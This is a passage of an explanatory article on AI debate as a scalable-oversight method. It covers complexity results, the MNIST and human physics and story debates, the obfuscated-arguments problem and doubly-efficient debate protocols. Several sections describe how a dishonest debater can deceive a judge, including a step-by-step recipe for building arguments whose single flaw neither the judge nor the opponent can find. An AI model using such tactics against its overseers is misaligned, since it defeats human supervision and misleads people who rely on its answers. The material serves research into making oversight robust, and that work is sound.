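| a number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

Alice makes the choices marked "there is" (∃), and Bob makes those marked "for every" (∀). The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved that it is even larger than P.

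By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is short because it relies on a textbook result, that every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row of the table. Alice and Bob then take turns making the choices in the formula. If the formula is true, Alice always has a statement that keeps the rest of it true, whatever Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false.

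The textbook result relies on the same repeated halving that reduced a calculation of 64 steps to six splits. A machine with 100 bits of memory has at most 2^100 states, and if it returns to an earlier state it will loop forever, so any answer it gives must come within 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. Alice claims that the machine answers "yes" and says what its memory holds halfway through, and Bob picks the half that he disputes. After 100 such rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check against the machine's rules. The whole exchange takes about 10,000 bits, although the full calculation would be too long for anyone to write out.

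The converse also holds, because a computer with enough time can work out the result of perfect play by going through the tree one line at a time while remembering only the current line. Debates of polynomial length with such judges can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Polynomial time can still be too long for a person, and the 2018 result does not measure how much of the debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures this by the number of queries the judge makes to the debate's transcript. It proves that on the order of log n queries are enough to decide any problem of size n that debates of polynomial length can decide. The exact result is for PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE in which the computer also receives some fixed advice for each problem size. Doubling the problem size raises the bound on queries by only a constant, but the debaters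 still have unlimited computing power.

### Counting primes with twenty halvings

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how such a debate works. There are 82,025 primes among the 2^20 = 1,048,576 numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. A judge working alone would have to test about a million numbers to confirm that count. At two minutes each, this would take some 35,000 hours, or about 17 working years.

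Suppose Alice claims the range contains 82,026 primes because she counts 1 as a prime. She must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range. Subtracting that number from her total gives her count for the upper half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and so on.

| Halvings | Disputed numbers | Alice's count | True count |
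| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1,048,575 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 0 to 524,287 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 0 to 262,143 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 0 to 131,071 | 12,252 | 12,251 |
| 18 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 19 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge subtracts twenty times and checks whether 1 is a prime. The debate consists of twenty counts by Alice and twenty choices by Bob. At two minutes each, these take about 80 minutes to read. Alice could try to hide the error by claiming 43,395 primes in the lower half and 38,631 in the upper half, but then both counts would be wrong and Bob could attack either.

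Bob's job is much harder than the judge's. At the first halving, he has to know that there are 43,390 primes below 524,288, not 43,391. If he picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend it truthfully to the end and win even though her total is false. If only one half is wrong at each stage and Bob guesses, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing correctly all twenty times.

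An honest Alice needs the same knowledge. If she gives the correct total but says that the lower half has 43,389 primes, her count for the upper half becomes 38,636, which is one too many. Bob can attack that count and win, even though her total was right.

A computer can count the primes in this example almost instantly, but this soon becomes impossible as the numbers get longer. For n-bit numbers, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so the debaters' work is still exponential in n. At 200 bits, each debater who has to compute the count needs about 10^30 steps, while the judge needs only 200 halvings and one primality test.

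Halving also makes some simple questions slow to settle. Irving's example is the average height of everyone in the world. Alice has to state averages for smaller and smaller groups until the dispute reaches one person, which takes about 33 halvings for eight billion people. Instead, she could state one average, and the judge could measure one randomly chosen person and deduct points in proportion to the squared difference between that person's height and her answer. Her best move would then be to state the true average.

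A dishonest Alice can also exploit randomness. If each step of a simulation includes chance events, she can choose events that are individually plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely result, leaving Bob no single false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance solves this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play that version.

### A debate about pixels

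No language model could hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only the four or six pixels that they take turns revealing, one at a time.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. The debaters needed no training, because a search program picked each of their moves by simulating 10,000 continuations against the judge. In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The program played nine games on each image, one for each false digit, and the liar scored a win if it won any of them.

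| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar must commit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column of percentages shows how often the judge recognised the digit, and the other two show how often the honest debater won. Part of the improvement in the last column comes from an easier task, because the judge only compares the two disputed digits instead of choosing among all ten. The column where the liar may change digit is the fairer comparison, because there the honest debater wins only if the judge picks the correct digit out of all ten. In that column, debate adds 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

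Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from evidence that two opponents have selected, but it hardly tests whether the judge can follow a deep argument. The debaters know more than the judge, but they do not need to reason better. They cannot lie about a pixel, and they cannot use one pixel to refute another or to break a claim into subclaims. The honest debater also knows the correct digit from the start, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the prime-counting game.

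Kovařík and Carey turned this setup into a mathematical model in which the answer depends on features of the world and each argument truthfully reveals one feature. If the answer depends on N features and each debater may reveal N, the judge reaches the right answer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone. With fewer rounds, the judge's error can be large. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of four switches are on, with each debater allowed to reveal three features. If the honest debater reveals three switches and the other reveals only irrelevant facts, the judge still considers both answers equally likely, although both debaters know which is right.

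Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. Alice might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob might call it a blade of grass, and Alice would reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, and Alice reveals it. This game comes closer to a chain of objections and replies. The researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they only played informally and published no win rates.

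### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Irving and colleagues base the usefulness of debate on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say this has to be tested separately in each setting. If it is true, they hope honesty will be the best strategy for both debaters, training will find that strategy, and the resulting AIs will be about as capable as those trained without safety measures.

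Irving gave an example of how a liar might get caught. The question is whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP, and the judge knows little about either. A debater who gives a false definition of NP loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. A more careful liar may claim that a suitable algorithm exists. The opponent asks to see it, so the liar has to invent one, and the opponent can then narrow the dispute to a line of algebra that the judge can check. In an informal trial, however, Irving argued the honest side of a computer science question, and the judge misunderstood the question early on. Nobody corrected the misunderstanding, which made the honest case much harder to win.

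The PSPACE theorem assumes a judge with limited time who makes no mistakes. But human judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a single line of debate may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Demski describes a judge who approves any travel route the AI describes with words like "peaceful", without checking the distance. He argues that later statements mainly correct such a judge's errors, and that debate may only reach answers a careful person could have checked directly. This would put its power closer to NP than to PSPACE.

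The theorem also assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with PSPACE as only an analogy. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, as later happened in debates between people. Training may also fail to settle on honesty. If both debaters become honest, they could lose the unused skill of exposing lies, and the first one to start lying again would then win.

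A debater can honestly answer that a question is too hard, provided they have to defend that answer like any other. In a debate limited to 100 statements about who wins a certain game, Alice might claim that the game will take too long to settle. The two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob has not won after 100 moves, her claim stands.

### Who has to find the decomposition

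Irving and colleagues developed debate while studying amplification, a method in which a person splits a question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The AI may split the subquestions further. If the person never thinks of an important subquestion, the final answer may be wrong. Irving's example is a group of people assessing a job applicant without asking whether the applicant's name has influenced them. In a debate, the opponent can raise that question.

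Shah described the difference in the comments on Demski's essay with two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. The strong version is that a person can either answer any question correctly or break it into subquestions and combine the answers to those into the right answer. The weak version is only that every question with a correct answer has a decomposition tree that supports that answer. The person must be able to check the pieces at the bottom of the tree, and to check each higher step assuming the answers below it are correct. The person must also never approve a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

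Amplification needs the strong version because people have to find the subquestions themselves. Debate needs only the weak version, plus debaters strong enough to find the tree, because the judge doesn't need to know how they found it. The honest debater can simply state the subclaims and their answers, let the opponent dispute one, and repeat this until the judge can check the disputed piece.

But after twenty halvings in the prime-counting game, the judge has tested only one number and takes Alice's counts for all the others on trust, because Bob did not dispute them. Demski was uneasy about a judge who treats claims about huge computations as true until someone refutes them, since this amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest.

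He also doubted the weak version, that every question with a correct answer has a tree that a person can check. He compared it to claiming that every problem is in PSPACE. It would be true by definition if "correct" meant "supported by such a tree", but then we wouldn't learn from it how many of the questions we care about have such a tree.

Debate suits mathematics well. Suppose Alice claims the first error in a proof of several thousand pages is in Lemma 23.8. The debaters can narrow the dispute to one inference, and the judge may be able to check its logic without understanding all of its terms. If Alice loses, she cannot move on to another lemma, because she said this was the first error. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy even about this example, since a judge who does not know what the terms mean might miss a flaw.

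Forecasts and other judgments based on experience are harder to break into parts. Someone who has studied years of weather records may correctly feel that it will rain tomorrow without being able to name the observations that led to the prediction. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had some ideas for including such intuitions in debates but had not solved the problem.

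## Human debates in which neither side could find the flaw

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater always knows which of the opponent's claims is false, but real debaters often don't. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in all three roles (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means the rules allowed. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

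The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water and then melts into that same amount of water. A dishonest debater can use the bubble to make many arguments for a wrong answer.

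### How the team repaired the rules

At first the debaters took turns writing short passages of free text. This did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking a different question. A judge who doesn't know the physics can easily mistake this evasion for a fair question.

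The team then divided debates into rounds. In each round, each debater supports their answer with a few short claims and objects to the other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained why the judge should not choose which claim to pursue. If two physicists each allege a mistake in the other's argument, a listener can't tell which allegation to follow up, but the physicists can. When a randomly selected debater made the choice instead, the dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was their turn to choose, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could check.

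The team therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. If only one debater is willing to accept the deduction, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. A debater who knows where a mistake is can accept several deductions, because winning will more than make up for them, while one who attacks a sound argument loses points every time and never reaches a mistake.

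Claims that are only probable needed their own scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano, who reported on the later experiments in *Debate update* (2020), used a score that measures how much the truth favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the liar gains 0.03 bits if the claim is true and loses 7.6 bits if it is false, an average loss of about 0.12 bits.

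A debater may also know that two claims cannot both be true but not know which one is false. Giving each claim a 50% chance of being true would not show that they conflict. The revised rules let the honest debater say that the first claim has a 50% chance, and that the second is certainly false if the first is true.

Several smaller rule changes dealt with ambiguous language. Debaters argue about which of two answers is better, because people can disagree endlessly about whether a vague claim is "true". They can also dispute whether a set of true claims gives a misleading impression. To stop a dishonest debater from changing what a word means partway through, the opponent can question a copy of that debater from earlier in the debate, a method called cross-examination. People can't be copied, so human debaters approximated this by going back to an earlier round or bringing in a teammate who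 had not seen the later ones.

Some of the online workers the team hired as judges read carelessly or reasoned badly. The team therefore required judges to answer all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and to get at least one easy physics question wrong.

### A flaw that neither debater can name

All these rules help a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is. Barnes found a case where the honest debater didn't know this when she played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she argued that one pipe would squirt farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where water flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step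 was at fault. A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other, and debate is supposed to reduce the decision to one small claim.

Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long one with a wrong conclusion in which neither debater can find a faulty step. Both may know that the conclusion is wrong, but so few steps are faulty that a search without clues will probably miss them. The problem arises only if an honest debater with a long, sound argument cannot convince the judge that the opponent could point out a flaw if there were one.

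Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two very large primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes and points to a primality test, a procedure that can recognise such a number without finding its factors. The liar says no, and makes two claims:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

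The liar picks X so that both claims look about equally likely. At least one of them is false, but the honest debater does not know which.

The smaller of the two primes must lie below the square root of RSA-2048. If "above X" means between X and that square root, exactly one of the claims is false. A debater who could always name the false one could make the liar split that claim's range again, and after about a thousand splits only the prime would be left. Always naming the false claim therefore amounts to factoring RSA-2048, which is far too hard for the debaters.

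The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong. The liar can likewise say that some step in the proof that the primality test works must be wrong, but that it is hard to tell which.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to succeed. The proof for the primality test is fairly short, so a judge can expect a debater to find any error in it. Factoring, however, is known to be difficult. The honest debater could use this difference to explain why failing to point out an error in the liar's claims means little. In the physics problems, they saw no obvious difference of this kind between honest and dishonest arguments.

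### One wrong step among 1,024

Suppose the liar's argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one of them is wrong. Halving the argument ten times leaves a single step. If the honest debater has no idea which half contains the error, each choice has a 50% chance of being right, and the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and the liar wins.

A debate like this still takes the judge only 40 minutes, because ten halvings produce twenty claims and each takes two minutes to read. But finding the error by repeating the debate with blind choices would take 1,024 debates on average, or about 680 hours. Reading all 1,024 steps would take 34 hours.

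So the exponential search has returned, and now the honest debater has to do it. Each extra layer doubles the number of steps, so the error could be in about a million places with 20 layers and about a trillion with 40. The liar only has to write two new claims per layer, on whichever line the debate follows.

The judge also loses the main reason for trusting a single line of argument, because the silence of an opponent who is guessing is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. If the opponent would find an existing flaw only once in 1,024 tries, a judge who initially thought a flaw was 50% likely should still think it 49.98% likely after the opponent finds none.

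More errors make the honest debater's task only slightly easier. Suppose an argument has 32 errors spread evenly among 1,024 steps. With each blind choice, the debater loses about half of the remaining errors, so about one is left after five choices. The debater will probably miss that one during the next five halvings. The overall chance of ending on an error is one in 32.

### How to build such an argument

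Irving and others had already pointed out that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a liar can build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The liar picks a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends both points in the same way. If any of the subclaims are false, the liar can use them as assumptions that make a false answer easy to defend.

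A small example in formal logic shows why the error is hard to locate. Let F be the false statement the liar wants to defend, and let A be a statement with an even chance of being true. The liar claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the liar's claims is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false.

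The liar then defends A with another uncertain statement, B, and defends "A implies F" with a third one, C. This gives four claims, and exactly one of them is false:

| A | B or C | The only false claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each further round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false, so ten rounds produce the 1,024 steps counted earlier. The liar doesn't need to know whether A, B or C is true, but the method works only if the honest debater doesn't know either. Anyone who could tell whether A is true would know which half to attack. The liar therefore needs a supply of relevant questions that both debaters find hard.

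### Why an honest argument can look the same

Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for several physics problems. The dishonest ones concern an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no way to locate the flaws in these trees short of checking every point, and the early splits gave no clue about which half contained the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also published two honest trees for comparison. Each already had around 30 points, although less than half of it had been worked out. At the bottom, the two debaters hardly disagreed, and their largest difference was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater there, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

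Long arguments need such high confidence because each added step is another chance for error. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 74% of the time. At 96% per step, this falls to 29%. A liar can therefore attack a sound argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake somewhere, without naming one.

When one debater presents a complicated argument and the other insists that it has a flaw but cannot point to it, the judge has trouble telling whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one, so the judge can tell them apart reliably only by checking a large share of the steps. If there is enough time or computing power for that, both debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a model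 trained to imitate human judges look for errors.

An expert may still find the dishonest argument suspicious. Barnes told AXRP that in mechanics she might notice when someone avoided an argument about energy, which is usually simpler than one about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The debaters could hold a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. But Barnes pointed out that the honest debater's reason may just be a feeling that comes from solving many similar problems, and a judge can't check that feeling step by step.

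Banning arguments that differ from how the debater actually reached the answer doesn't help either. An honest expert may have taken shortcuts that a layperson wouldn't accept, and has to replace them with a long explanation. Honest arguments can therefore also be long and depend on every step.

### Arguments that random checks can support

Barnes and Christiano had expected skilled debaters to find the important parts of an enormous argument tree and show through a short dispute that the judge could trust the rest. The experiments led them to conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if debaters could find its flaws by choosing branches at random. The argument must therefore be small enough for a random search to find a single error, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many errors.

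Checking a robust conclusion, one that can survive some wrong steps, can take much less work. Suppose a conclusion based on 1,024 steps fails only if at least a tenth of them are wrong. If it does fail, 44 random checks will find a wrong step about 99% of the time, and 44 would be enough even for a million steps. But if one wrong step can overturn the conclusion, 44 checks will find a lone error among the 1,024 steps only about 4% of the time.

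Barnes and Christiano think that debaters limited to polynomial time can support only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is much like NP, except that the checker may use random choices and has to be right only with high probability. Someone still has to be able to write out a proof of polynomial length. This is far weaker than the PSPACE result, but it allows arguments much longer than a person could read, as long as they are small relative to the computation used in training.

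Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions fall outside this limit. Experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument that lets a layperson check every step and become equally sure. An AI might likewise rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In a debate, it could claim one success rate for the first half of its training data and another for the second half, and invite the opponent to dispute either claim. But neither debater would remember the data well enough to continue. Barnes and Christiano suggested that researchers would need either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or other reasons to trust what models learn from data.

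The evidence was informal. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The team had written a number of obfuscated arguments and judged for themselves that the arguments seemed to work, she said, and she didn't think others necessarily had to be convinced. Shah, who summarised the findings for the Alignment Newsletter, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought techniques for making AI systems robust might also help with it.

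### Debates about short stories

A later experiment with human debaters had more encouraging results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about science fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. Most of the 19 participants were students on the New York University debate team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations from the story. The judges decided when to stop, and each extra round lowered their score by a twentieth of a point, on a scale where giving both answers a 50% chance scores minus one.

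For comparison, other judges talked to a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

| Setting | Sessions | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04), and the researchers added the consultants only partway through the study. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultations.

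Michael and colleagues then examined why some debates ended with an incorrect verdict. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round. The researchers described only 4% as hard for an attentive judge to follow, probably a single debate, since about 24 verdicts were wrong.

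That is some evidence that dishonest debaters don't automatically resort to obfuscation, or don't succeed with it. It is indirect, because an obfuscated argument can be easy to read and still contain an error that nobody finds. But in nearly half of the failed debates, the researchers later identified evidence that the honest debater should have used, so the flaw could have been found.

The stories also made lies easier to expose than the physics problems did. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read the text, and a single quotation could often refute a false claim about it. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters, so an honest debater could search the whole text. In a physics debate, the honest side may have to find an error in a chain of unfamiliar reasoning, and no quotation will settle the matter. Michael and colleagues warn that their results might not carry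 over to larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning skill, and that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies. They also say that some questions might lead even the best debaters to arguments too complex for the judge.

### Other methods have the same weakness

Irving told Reed in an 80,000 Hours interview on 29 June 2026 that the problem still had no good solution. By then, researchers had proposed protocols in which debaters dispute probabilities, and others that reject arguments a few errors could overturn. Irving argued that even a superintelligent model may be good at producing evidence for a claim but bad at finding the evidence against it. If the evidence it misses should have decided the question, the wrong side wins.

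He thought there was a good chance that any method of scalable oversight would run into this problem once AI systems become too capable for people to supervise reliably. His examples were amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Both rely on an AI to notice what is wrong with an answer, though neither needs two debaters.

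In a reply to a comment on the 2020 findings, Barnes had explained how this could happen in amplification. A question may be split into subquestions that the model can't answer, and its mistakes then make the answer to the original question wrong. The person who combines the answers can't always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the entire tree of subquestions.

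## Doubly-efficient debate, in which every step is written out and one is disputed

An obfuscated argument succeeds because finding the faulty step takes more work than the honest debater can do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates to let the honest debater win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent who does an exponential amount. The 2018 theory limited only the judge's work, so an honest AI might have had to search through every possible solution to win. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater's work is limited too.

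The main example is an AI that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But if lawyers had to read a whole contract each time they gave the AI feedback, training would be far too expensive. The aim is for lawyers to read only a few sentences of each contract, however long it is.

### What the debaters and the judge may do

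The theory treats the AI's task as a calculation with T steps. Some steps follow a fixed rule, such as adding two numbers. Others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no.

When a debater consults the oracle, the debater uses its training to predict what a person would say, which takes no human time. Real people answer the judge's queries, so the number of those queries measures the human effort a debate requires. After training, the debate still runs for each question but without people, and users receive the first debater's answer unless the second points out a flaw.

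The protocol uses two debaters because of the closed box. Several methods, called interactive proofs, let a weak computer check the work of a single strong one. They use the exact code of the calculation, and their main theorems fail when the calculation can consult a closed box. Human judgement is such a box, because no one has the code for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two debaters can replace the code.

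Suppose Alice argues that the answer is yes and Bob argues that it is no. A protocol works if the honest debater, the one arguing for the correct answer, can win with a probability clearly above one half whatever the other does. The honest debater must do this within a time limit, while the dishonest one has unlimited computing time.

### A dispute over one recorded step

The simplest protocol assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question:

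1. Alice writes down the result of all T steps.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those results. If the step follows from them, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's record is correct, Bob has no false step to name. If her final answer is wrong, an honest Bob can do the calculation himself and compare the two records from the beginning. The first result that differs depends only on earlier results that both records share, so Alice must have made an error at that step. Extra computing power doesn't help her, because the step would still be wrong.

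The theory assumes that Bob can check each step as well as a person could, so he can always tell which step is wrong. In the physics debates, the honest debater could not always do this.

Each honest debater has to run the calculation only once, which takes on the order of T log T time. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The judge needs time on the order of l log T, where l is the length of one question to the oracle, and asks people at most one question. At two minutes per step, a person would need about 33,000 hours to check a million steps, but only two minutes to check the disputed one.

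### Cross-examination with a saved copy

The recorded step is one form of cross-examination. The other is to question an earlier copy of the opponent, as in the physics debates. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the copy is from just after the opponent wrote the claim being examined. The debater can ask the copy the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer.

Suppose a liar claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four, and the liar has counted 5 twice. Whichever half Bob attacks, the liar can say that it includes 5. But a saved copy of the liar doesn't know which half Bob will attack. If Bob asks the copy which half contains 5, it has to commit to an answer that makes one of the counts wrong, or give conflicting answers that Bob can show to the judge.

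If the debaters are all-powerful, letting Bob question separate copies of Alice extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be too long to write down, but Bob can ask one copy of Alice about one part of it and another copy about a different part. Since the copies cannot communicate, they can stay consistent only by answering from the same fixed proof, and if that proof has an error, Bob can lead the judge to it.

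Brown-Cohen and colleagues put both forms into one definition. The debaters and the judge can question separate copies that do not communicate, and the judge may read only selected parts of the record. With language models, questioning a copy can mean running the same model again without the earlier messages. Both forms stop Alice from changing her story after she hears the objection, but the written record requires her to produce the whole story first.

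Without cross-examination, the protocol repeatedly halves the calculation, as in the proof of the PSPACE theorem. The debaters' work is still on the order of T log T. In each round, Bob has to rerun both halves of the disputed part, which adds up to fewer than 2T steps over the whole debate. But the judge has to check the memory state that Alice gives for each halfway point. If the memory holds a million bits and the calculation has about a million steps, there are about 20 halvings, so the judge has to check about 20 million bits. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the bits that the disputed step uses.

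### Judgements that vary by chance

People often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous or a study is flawed. In a second version of the protocol, the oracle therefore works like a survey that asks one randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of a yes. The debaters now build the record together, one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next result is a yes, given the record so far.
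2. A copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part.
3. If the sum is at most p, the record gets a yes, and otherwise a no.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from p.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record is the verdict. He gains nothing by stopping it when p is accurate, because the survey will probably confirm p and he will lose.

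In the original game, a liar could choose convenient chance events. The random numbers prevent this because their sum is random if either of the two is truly random, so a liar cannot control it alone.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan for the AI to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse them statistically. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at this one study. If about three quarters of them see the flaw, Alice wins the whole debate.

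### Why small errors must not matter much

No survey can measure a probability exactly, so Alice can shift each p by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over a million steps, these shifts could add up to a different answer. To rule this out, the theorem requires the calculation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that

|P − P′| < K · δ.

P is the probability that the calculation ends in a yes with the true judgements, and P′ is the same probability with slightly different judgements. δ is the largest change in any single question's probability of a yes. If K is 2 and no question's probability changes by more than one percentage point, P and P′ differ by less than two percentage points.

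Averages meet this condition easily. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The share of yes answers will typically change by a percentage point or less. But if the calculation determines whether the number of yes answers is odd, a single error reverses the result, and the recorded answers give the right result only 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a statistic is hardly meaningful when the answers are uncertain.

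The paper's own contract example fits the condition badly. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if every passage is. The contract always passes if raters are certain to approve each passage, but it passes only 37% of the time if they approve each one with a probability of 99.9%. A change of 0.1 percentage points per passage therefore changes the contract's chance of passing by 63 points, so K is over 600. The simpler protocol can handle such a contract, but only if people agree about every passage.

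The table shows how the work grows in each version, leaving out constant factors. S is the size of the memory, and the dishonest debater can do any amount of work.

| Version | Each honest debater | Judge's time | Questions to people | Honest side wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed judgements, halving | T log T | S log T | constant | always |
| Fixed judgements, full record | T log T | l log T | constant | always |
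| Judgements vary by chance | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² | at least 60% of the time |

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises the 60%. Every calculation of T steps meets the Lipschitz condition for some K on the order of T, but the judge would then need about T² answers, more than checking every step would take. The protocol saves human work only when K is well below the square root of T.

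The constant factors are also large. For K = 1, the judge has to check Alice's probability to within 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. The published protocol uses about 20 million answers for this (192 × 150² × ln 100), while an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 for a margin of error that small. If a calculation includes a million human judgements, asking people to make all of them would take less human work than the protocol. The human work is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the calculation. These numbers come from a proof, though, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce them. The researchers also verified a slightly different version of the theorem, with other constants, in the proof-checking program Lean 4.

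Random disagreement is also the only kind of human error the theorem covers. If most people give the same wrong answer to a question, the protocol treats that answer as correct. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem, because debaters might exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

### When the AI must also find the plan

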